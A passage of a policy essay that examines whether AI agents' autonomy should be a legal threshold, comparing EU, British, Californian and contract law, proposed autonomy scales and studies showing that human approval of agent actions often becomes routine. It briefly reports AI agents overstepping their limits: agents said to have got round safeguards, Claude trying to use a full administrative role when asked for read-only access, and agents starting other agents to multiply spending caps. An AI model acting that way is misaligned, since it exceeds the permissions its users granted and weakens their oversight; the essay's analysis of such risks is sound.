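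Autonomy matters more in the rules for the models inside agents. Officials can consider a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools when deciding whether it poses "systemic risk", a finding that brings extra risk-management duties for its developer. But they weigh these factors alongside others, and the Act sets no level of autonomy at which the duties begin.

### Risk classes and human oversight

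The Act's strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which it mostly identifies by field. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. A simple program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, but an agent that spends weeks comparing suppliers and ordering laptops is not, even if nobody supervises it.

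The human role can affect whether a system belongs to this class. A system in a listed field can fall outside it if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished, unless it profiles people. Developers therefore have a reason to describe software as preparing a decision rather than making one, much as weapons developers have a reason to call their products semi-autonomous.

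Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Oversight must suit the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy", so a more autonomous system may need more oversight. The Act does not define any levels of autonomy.

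Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each action. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most agents, the ability to intervene may be enough. That is weak protection if the agent works quickly, because a person might stop it only after it has sent 300 emails that cannot be recalled.

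None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Cooley reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system did take effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's announcement of guidelines on that duty, quoted by RAPS, mentions "chatbots and AI agents".

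*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability among the rules that apply to agents alongside the AI Act. Data protection law comes closest to having a threshold for autonomy, although it applies the threshold to decisions rather than machines.

### "Solely automated" decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

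A one-line rule that rejects every loan applicant below a certain income can make solely automated decisions, while an agent that researches a market for three days and writes a report for a manager makes none. According to Cyberwerksuite, a software vendor, Spain's data protection agency applies the same reasoning to agents, looking at a decision's effects and the degree of meaningful human intervention rather than at whether the technology is autonomous.

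The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule by having a person click "accept" at the end of the process. The EU Court of Justice made that harder on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will pay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, arguing that it merely supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

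The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's step had counted, the applicant could have lost the protection of Article 22, because the agency would have said that it made no decision and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

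The ruling therefore depends on how much influence the software has in practice, rather than whether a person formally takes the last step. By contrast, under Directive 3000.09, an operator's five-second approval is enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous. The Court did not specify how often a lender must depart from the scores to show that it does not draw strongly on them. Refusal rates, which the lender holds, would be good evidence.

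In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's dismissals of several drivers counted as automated decisions because its employees' part in the process was little more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a later €825 million fine on Uber to decisions under Article 22.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

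The Act clarified the definition but loosened the rules for decisions that meet it. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person, allow objections and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, as describing a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

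The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that certain cases do or do not qualify. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026. Chambers, a legal directory, explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Organisations have applied the idea inconsistently, according to the ICO's draft impact assessment (2026). In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

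The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence" the result. A computer's decision is therefore not entirely automated if an intelligence officer could have rejected it but never looked at it, though it probably would be if a bank employee did the same. Britain's tests for drones and for cars differ in much the same way.

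Regulators have resisted the idea that autonomy reduces a company's responsibility. In October 2026 the ICO contacted several developers after reports that agents had got round safeguards, and asked businesses for evidence of how they control their agents. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the ICO's technology director as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". A July 2026 note from the French regulator, CNIL (2026), goes further and proposes making human approval compulsory for agents' most critical decisions.

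### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator has given the most precise account of what a human reviewer must do. Its rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially" replaces, human decision-making. To avoid that description, a company needs a person who:

- knows how to interpret the software's output
- reviews that output along with any other relevant information
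- has the authority to change the decision

The rules apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Companies that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. From then on, they must notify people before using it, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. An employee who sees only a score and a green button has nothing to check the score against, however senior they are. The rules set no minimum time, but a company whose staff cleared 80 files an hour would struggle to show that its staff had analysed each one.

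Since October 2025, separate California rules on workplace discrimination have covered software that merely "facilitates" a human decision. The rules apply even if a person reviews the software's recommendation, because the software can still discriminate.

Some of these tests can be compared by applying them to a lender's software:

| What the software does | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | British data law |
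|---|---|---|---|
| Scores loan applicants, and an officer weighs the score against the whole file | High-risk | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Scores loan applicants, and an officer nearly always follows the score | High-risk | Covered | Probably covered |
| Refuses loan applicants by itself | High-risk | Covered | Covered |
| Compares suppliers and orders laptops by itself | Not high-risk | Not covered, since it decides nothing important about a person | Not covered, for the same reason |

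The program in the last row may be the most autonomous of the four, because it chooses its own steps and spends money without approval. The main legal question about it is whether the lender must pay for the laptops.

### Contracts that machines make

In the United States the lender would normally have to pay. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". Two such agents can form a binding contract even if no person knew what they were doing. A federal law from 2000 also recognises these contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

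The definition covers both vending machines and AI agents without distinguishing between them. The word "agent" is misleading because the statute treats the program as a tool. A human agent, such as an estate agent, has legal duties and can exceed their authority, but a program has no duties, so the law attributes its actions to whoever uses it. The drafters foresaw software that would learn and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

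The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, took a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting of July 2024. It covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review its actions or intervene. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The model law has no legal force until a state enacts it.

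These rules work well as long as software does roughly what its owner expects. In 2017 the trading firm B2C2's software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the Singaporean exchange Quoine, which then reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against the exchange in 2020. To decide whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a mistake, the court considered what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. It could do this because the software followed fixed rules. If an agent built on a language model had negotiated the price, its programmer might have had no view about prices.

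UNCITRAL offers states an optional rule for this problem. The other party may not rely on a machine's action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A supplier that sold an agent 4,000 laptops for a 40-person office might be unable to enforce the order. The rule depends on what people could foresee, so it does not require measuring autonomy. But it would often help users of less predictable agents, because they can more easily say that they did not expect an action.

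Outside contract law, courts and legislators have also been unwilling to treat the machine as separately responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot's wrong advice about a refund, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026 a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault.

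### Proposed scales for AI agents

Researchers have tried to measure autonomy, which these laws do not do, but they do not yet agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two leading developers. OpenAI emphasises accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises a model's control over its own process and tools.

#### Five roles for the user

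The most influential scale so far comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to work without its user, and name each level after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one agent and one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI:

- Operator: the user plans the work and searches for sources, while the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code.
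- Collaborator: the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's advice and preferences.
- Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for an important action.
- Observer: the agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off.

Because the model and tools are the same each time, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new setting.

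To find an agent's autonomy level, an evaluator would first run it without help, then gradually add human involvement until it succeeded at enough tasks. This test partly undermines the distinction between autonomy and capability. A careless agent that never consults anyone might fail alone and pass only with constant help, so it would receive a low level even though it acts without asking. A regulator would need a second test to check whether the agent stops when it should consult somebody and nobody answers.

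The "user" in this scale may be another AI system, so a program could operate even an agent at the lowest level, with no person involved. A law that used the scale to guarantee human control would have to require a human user.

#### Power as well as independence

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that autonomy is only one of four dimensions that regulators need. Their autonomy scale has six levels, adapted from SAE's levels for cars. The other dimensions are an agent's efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and the generality of its abilities. An AI adviser that can only recommend trades poses less risk than one that can carry out trades worth millions, even if both reach their conclusions without help.

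Their efficacy score depends on how much an agent can change and on whether it operates in a simulation, in the real world through human intermediaries, or directly on physical objects. The last two categories leave out an agent that empties a bank account or deletes a hospital's records, because it acts without an intermediary but touches no physical object. Many agents now in use work this way, so a regulator would need to add a category for them.

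Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the state's media and technology regulator, IMDA, draws the same distinction more simply. It separates an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). The framework's four levels of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues, range from a person who reviews every action to one who only observes.

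The IMDA allows companies to choose different levels for different actions by an agent. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. The current version also advises companies to monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. These figures would be useful evidence in a British or Californian dispute over whether a human review was genuine, because someone who approves everything within two seconds is probably not assessing each decision.

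Newer proposals build on the distinction between freedom and permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels, from observing only, through acting after approval, to acting alone within set limits. At the top level, an agent may also pass some of its authority to other agents. Including delegation in the scheme is valuable because a person who authorised one agent may not know that it has set ten more to work.

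| Scale | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Academic proposal |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Academic proposal |
| IMDA | Action-space, and separately autonomy | Government guidance, voluntary |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | What an agent may do alone, after approval or through other agents | Technical proposal |

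None of the laws described here uses any of these scales. Singapore's framework comes closest to official adoption, but the ministry announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, presents it as guidance. A legal threshold based on levels would be easy to evade if a user could move an agent from "approver" to "observer" by changing a setting.

Companies may adopt the scales before legislators do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, already uses Feng and colleagues' levels, with stricter controls at the higher ones. In Europe, such a scale could gain legal weight through Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires oversight to match a system's level of autonomy but doesn't explain how to measure it. The European standards bodies drafting technical standards for the Act could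 define the levels without any change to the Act.

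## Would the military tests work for AI agents?

A law on AI agents could borrow the military definitions only if their terms have civilian counterparts. Suppose a British building company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches them with the company's orders and sends money from its bank account. The company could run it in five ways:

- Individual approval: a manager approves each payment before the agent sends it.
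- Approved list: the manager approves a list of invoices every Friday, and the agent pays them over the weekend.
- Spending limit: the agent may pay any supplier's invoice below £2,000 without asking.
- Ten-minute window: the agent announces each payment and sends it ten minutes later unless the manager cancels it.
- Unattended: the agent pays whatever it finds to be due, and nobody watches.

### Translating the military terms

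For a civilian agent, the equivalent of selecting and engaging a target is choosing an action that affects other people and carrying it out. For the invoice agent, that means choosing a payment and sending it. Reading an invoice and matching it with an order are more like finding and identifying a target, so the agent can do both while the manager still chooses what to pay. The manager then relies on the agent to tell whether an invoice is genuine, just as an officer may rely on software to tell whether an object is a tank.

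The military tests would be less precise for AI agents, because any use of force matters, while most of an agent's actions don't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers almost a million "tool calls", the separate actions that agents take through other software. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used its own model to make these judgements. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the share may be much higher for agents that handle money. Still, the figure suggests that a law could list the actions that matter, such as payments and deletions, and ignore most of the rest.

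The military test also doesn't cover harm from doing nothing. A weapon that doesn't fire usually harms nobody, unless it is defending someone, but an agent that overlooks a plumber's invoice may leave the plumber unable to pay the rent. Even a manager who approves each payment sees only the payments the agent proposes, not the invoices it left out. A civilian version of the test would have to count refusals and omissions as actions.

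For an AI agent, a "specific target group" becomes a bounded list of permitted objects. The invoices on Friday's list are much like the particular formation of tanks in the directive, because the manager has chosen that group. "Any invoice below £2,000" describes a type, like a model of tank, so the agent chooses which invoices to act on.

A list of 40 approved suppliers is harder to classify. If the target is the supplier, the manager has selected a specific group, and the agent could pay those suppliers any amount for years without counting as autonomous. If the target is the individual payment, the manager has not yet selected a target. The second reading is better because an agent can pay the same supplier every day, whereas a weapon can usually destroy a target only once.

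Bounded lists suit invoices better than tanks in one respect, because an invoice can be identified by its number, amount and bank account, whereas tanks can scatter after they are selected. But a fraudster might email new bank details after Friday's approval, and the agent might accept them. The manager would then have selected the invoice but not the account that received the money. The company could prevent this by making its payment software refuse any transfer that differs from the approved entry. That would be stricter than the directive's rule on homing missiles, which requires crews only to maximise the probability that the missile finds the selected targets and no others.

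For an AI agent, supervision would mean being able to stop the agent before it causes unacceptable harm. If an agent goes ahead with a payment unless its manager objects within ten minutes, the manager has plenty of time to stop one payment, as long as the money has not yet left the account. If the agent announces 300 payments at once, the manager has two seconds for each. A civilian rule would therefore need to account for the supervisor's workload as well as the length of the window. Because a manager may not realise that silence counts as consent, the rule could also borrow a Department of Defense requirement that controls clearly indicate "what actions operators need to perform" and which the system will perform.

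The Pentagon's rule for when a weapon needs a fresh review transfers best. A weapon goes back for approval after a substantial change in its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or the enemy countermeasures it faces. For the invoice agent, the equivalents are a new AI model, a new task, a new country, a new kind of payee and new methods of fraud. Raising its limit from £2,000 to £20,000 would presumably count as substantial, while correcting the layout of its reports would not. The main obstacle is that the company may rent the agent from a developer who replaces the underlying model without telling anyone. Developers would have to announce such changes, and customers would have to record which version they had approved.

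### How three tests classify the invoice agent

The US weapons test and the British vehicle test apply to the agent only by analogy. British data protection law could apply directly, but only to decisions that significantly affect an individual. The supplier in the table is therefore a self-employed plumber who badly needs the money.

| Arrangement | US weapons test | British vehicle test | Is the decision "solely automated"? |
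|---|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | No, if the manager's review is meaningful |
| Approved list | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous once the manager stops watching | No, if the manager reviewed the invoices |
| Spending limit | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless someone is watching | Yes |
| Ten-minute window | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if ten minutes is enough | Not autonomous while the manager is watching and ready to act | Yes, unless the manager reviews the payment in time |
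| Unattended | Autonomous | Autonomous | Yes |

The tests give different answers about the approved list because the US test depends on who chose the targets, and the British vehicle test depends on who is watching during the action. A car can become dangerous at any second, so it hardly matters that a person chose the destination. The US test gives the more sensible answer for invoices, because the important decision is which ones to pay, and sending the money is routine if the software blocks altered bank details.

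The tests also give different results for the ten-minute window. Under the US test, the agent is autonomous whether or not the manager is watching, because it doesn't need consent. Under the vehicle test, it could become autonomous whenever the manager stops watching. The vehicle test also fits payments badly because it requires someone to be ready for "immediate" intervention. A manager who checked the queue every five minutes could cancel any payment in time, but would not be monitoring the agent as closely as a driver monitors a car.

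Data protection law is the strictest of the three about individual approval. A manager who clicked "approve" without looking would satisfy the US test, but data protection law could still treat the decision as solely automated because the manager's involvement was not meaningful.

All three tests put the agent with a spending limit in much the same class as the unattended agent, and none takes the size of the possible loss into account. One mistake under the limit costs the company less than £2,000, while the unattended agent could empty the account in a single payment.

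### Thousands of small steps

An attack usually has a recognisable moment of engagement, but an agent may take thousands of small steps without one. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this makes some agents unsuitable for lethal operations. For example, a commander might order an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent would break the order into smaller goals, such as surveillance and identifying threats, and reprioritise them when a new aircraft appeared on radar. By the time an officer approved a strike, the agent would already have decided what to look for and which conflicting reports to rely on. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents.

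The invoice agent makes similar choices. It may treat two invoices as duplicates, or hold one back because a customer complained about the plumber's work. The list the manager sees doesn't show these choices.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) cites research by Ekelhof showing that people exercise control throughout a targeting cycle, not only when a weapon is fired. A civilian rule could likewise apply at more than one point. For example, it could require approval before money leaves the account and also require the agent to list the invoices it rejected, with reasons. This would work well for payments, which have a clear point of release, but less well for an agent that only advises, because its influence may come entirely from which information it reports.

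Small actions can also add up. Fifty payments of £1,900 stay within a £2,000 limit per payment but cost the company £95,000. The UN's draft text on autonomous weapons included a limit on the number of engagements, and the obvious counterpart is a cap on the agent's total daily spending.

### Permissions that change during a task

Officials classify a weapon before soldiers use it, but people often decide what an agent may do while it is working. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about such decisions. The practitioners' answers depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The invoice manager might start by approving each payment and choose "don't ask again" an hour later.

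Many people loosen the controls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version of the company's coding agent had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

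One solution is to follow the directive, which sends a weapon to senior review if it has even one autonomous mode. By the same logic, an agent with a "don't ask again" button would count as autonomous from the day the company installed it. The rule would be hard to evade, but it would cover so many agents that it would hardly distinguish between them.

A regulator could instead let employers lock the setting. Anthropic already allows administrators to fix the default mode for a whole organisation or to disable automatic approval. An agent locked to a setting that requires approval for each action could then count as semi-autonomous, and a log of permission changes would show which setting applied when the agent made a disputed payment.

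Permissions are also poor evidence of what a person wanted. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended. In a case inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt. Pentagon officials record a weapon's intended use in advance, but somebody who gives an agent broad access to save time has recorded almost nothing about what it should do with that access.

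### Agents that start other agents

The invoice agent might start a second agent to check bank details and a third to send the money. No single program would then both choose a payment and carry it out. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists autonomous coordination among the abilities that create new failures of control in military agents, and the problem is not specific to armed forces.

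A civilian law could copy the directive's rule that an operator must be a person. An arrangement in which one AI agent approves another's payment would then not count as semi-autonomous because of that approval. The rule would also fill a gap in Feng and colleagues' scale, in which the "user" can be another AI system.

The law could also treat the whole group of agents as one system. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* summarises a well-known account of meaningful human control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its results must be traceable to a person who understood what it could do. If the manager knew that the agent could start others, an investigator could trace a mistaken payment back through them to the manager, but otherwise the second condition would fail even with perfect records.

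Spending limits would have to apply to the group as well. Otherwise an agent with a daily cap of £10,000 could start nine more with the same cap, and together they could spend £100,000 a day.

### Approval that becomes routine

The most serious objection is that human approval may provide little protection. Experiments on automation bias suggest this, and in 2026 researchers collected direct evidence about people who supervise agents.

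*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Besides writing code, these agents ask to run commands and open files, which can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the code. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because they used agents more, but awareness of the danger had not made them careful.

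Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

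Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Evidence from real use also favours the automated check but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

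People did better in a shorter experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised 18 actions in a simulated day. Those who approved actions one by one accepted about 40 per cent of the requests that went beyond the agent's task. Fatigue may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's result, though the tasks also differed.

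In the same experiment's initial sample, participants who set four rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and the plausible range for the difference is about 10 to 40 points. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a spending limit a busy manager sets once will cover the important cases.

People may pay more attention when they approve a plan or a list than when they approve requests one at a time. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. They may reject plans because they dislike them, so this doesn't prove they would catch a dangerous one. Approving plans also fits what many users want. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent asks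 for help, 11 preferred to check in at key milestones.

Experienced users may also supervise an agent by interrupting it when needed instead of approving each action. In Anthropic's February study, new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of the agent's turns to around 9 per cent. Anthropic concluded that laws should not require a person to approve every action and should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively.

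That conclusion is reasonable for programming, where people can usually test code and discard it before anyone uses it. It is less convincing for payments, because someone who interrupts the invoice agent after it has paid a fraudster may never recover the money. Requiring approval still makes sense for large or unusual transfers.

The evidence is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the US test. That test would class an agent as semi-autonomous if a manager approves its 300 payments without reading them, but as autonomous if its payments pass through an effective automated check with no person involved. A law that put lighter duties on the first agent would encourage companies to choose that arrangement, which may well be less safe. A company could compare the two by planting false invoices and counting how many the manager and the automated check each catch.

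### One organisation's rules for its own weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Department of Defense, and it excludes autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, the closest military counterpart to software agents. It has therefore never required officials to decide what "selecting" and "engaging" mean for a program that acts only on computer networks. The definition might still work there, since the Pentagon may have had other reasons for the exclusion and CSIS thinks the definition can cover command software. But it has no track record in cyberspace, the setting that matters most for AI agents.

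A bigger difficulty is that the definition depends on an institution to apply and enforce it. The Pentagon can name the officials who must approve a weapon, and it can order tests and discipline a commander who ignores the conditions. A small building company may have only one manager and a part-time bookkeeper, and no regulator could hold a senior review for every such company.

The directive would be easier to copy as a large organisation's internal policy than as a general law. A bank or hospital group could require two executives to approve an agent before it could make payments without consent, and again before staff started using it. It could also test the agent in realistic conditions and keep a record of the approved version. A general law would have to limit reviews to a few dangerous uses or place the duty on developers, who don't know how each customer will set up the agent.

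### What scholars have borrowed from weapons law

Scholars who apply ideas from weapons law to AI agents have mostly borrowed the standard for human involvement, not the "select and engage" definition. Davidovic relies on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the phrase from the UN talks. Sahoo is concerned with the loss of meaningful human control. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) responds to the rapid development of language models and other general-purpose systems by arguing for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* tries to turn meaningful human control into a score with a threshold, so that lawyers could compare state cyber operations.

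All four works concern military or state systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) is broader and cites a 2017 argument by Heyns that meaningful human control should guide AI generally. It also uses a three-level model in which the most autonomous agents can change their own goals. This resembles the French definition of a fully autonomous weapon and has the same limitation, because an invoice agent could pay the wrong people for years without changing its goal.

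Borrowing the standard of "meaningful human control" avoids some problems with the definition, since nobody would have to decide whether 14 invoices are a specific target group. But it also brings in the long dispute over the word "meaningful", which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the "Achilles' Heel" of the weapons debate. Civilian law has made more progress on this point than diplomacy has, notably in California's three conditions for a human reviewer.

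### Should autonomy be a legal threshold?

The best argument for an autonomy threshold is that it could cover harmful uses that legislators did not foresee. An agent that pays invoices would normally fall outside the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act, however badly it behaved, but a rule for any agent that takes consequential actions without approval would cover it. If autonomy is a design decision, as Feng and colleagues argue, a regulator could also require a developer to add an approval step without judging how capable the model is.

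*Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the EU, Singapore and the US standards institute NIST for placing a chatbot and an agent that operates other software on one continuous scale. It argues that the two differ in structure, not just in degree, and need a sharper line than levels of autonomy can provide. This suggests a simple threshold based on access. An invoice agent would cross it if it could send money, but not if it could only read bank statements. An inspector could check this from the agent's permissions in a few minutes, though the threshold would put a payment agent with a £50 limit in the same class as one with no limit.

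The main argument against an autonomy threshold is that autonomy is a poor guide to harm. In its February study, Anthropic had its model score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. The scores are rough comparisons, but a law that started with the most autonomous agents would regulate the reminders before the medical records.

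Autonomy also depends heavily on the user. Wu and colleagues found that it varied more between developers than between kinds of work. Two companies could buy the same agent and fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so a certificate issued before the sale would reveal little about how autonomously the agent would operate in use. People may also have trouble understanding the levels. When Wu and colleagues tested a survey question based on Feng and colleagues' five roles, developers found the options slow and hard to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale.

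Classifying by use, as the EU largely does, avoids these problems. Even the draft technical standards for the AI Act do not treat "agent" as a legal category, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. But somebody has to keep the list of uses up to date.

Another approach is to consider what authority the agent had, without setting a threshold. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) analyses AI agents using the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It considers whether the case for applying this law becomes stronger as agents become more autonomous. It also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that agency "ceases to be useful" just where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. For the invoice agent, the question would be whether the company had authorised a payment of that size to that supplier, which companies already decide for their human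 staff.

Autonomy is therefore more useful as a second test than as the main one. A law could first identify actions that might cause serious or irreversible harm, and then specify how much a person must do. The company could let its agent pay small invoices alone, within a daily cap. A payment of £50,000 would need approval from a manager who had seen the invoice. A change of bank details would need a call to the supplier on a known number, even if the next payment was only £200.
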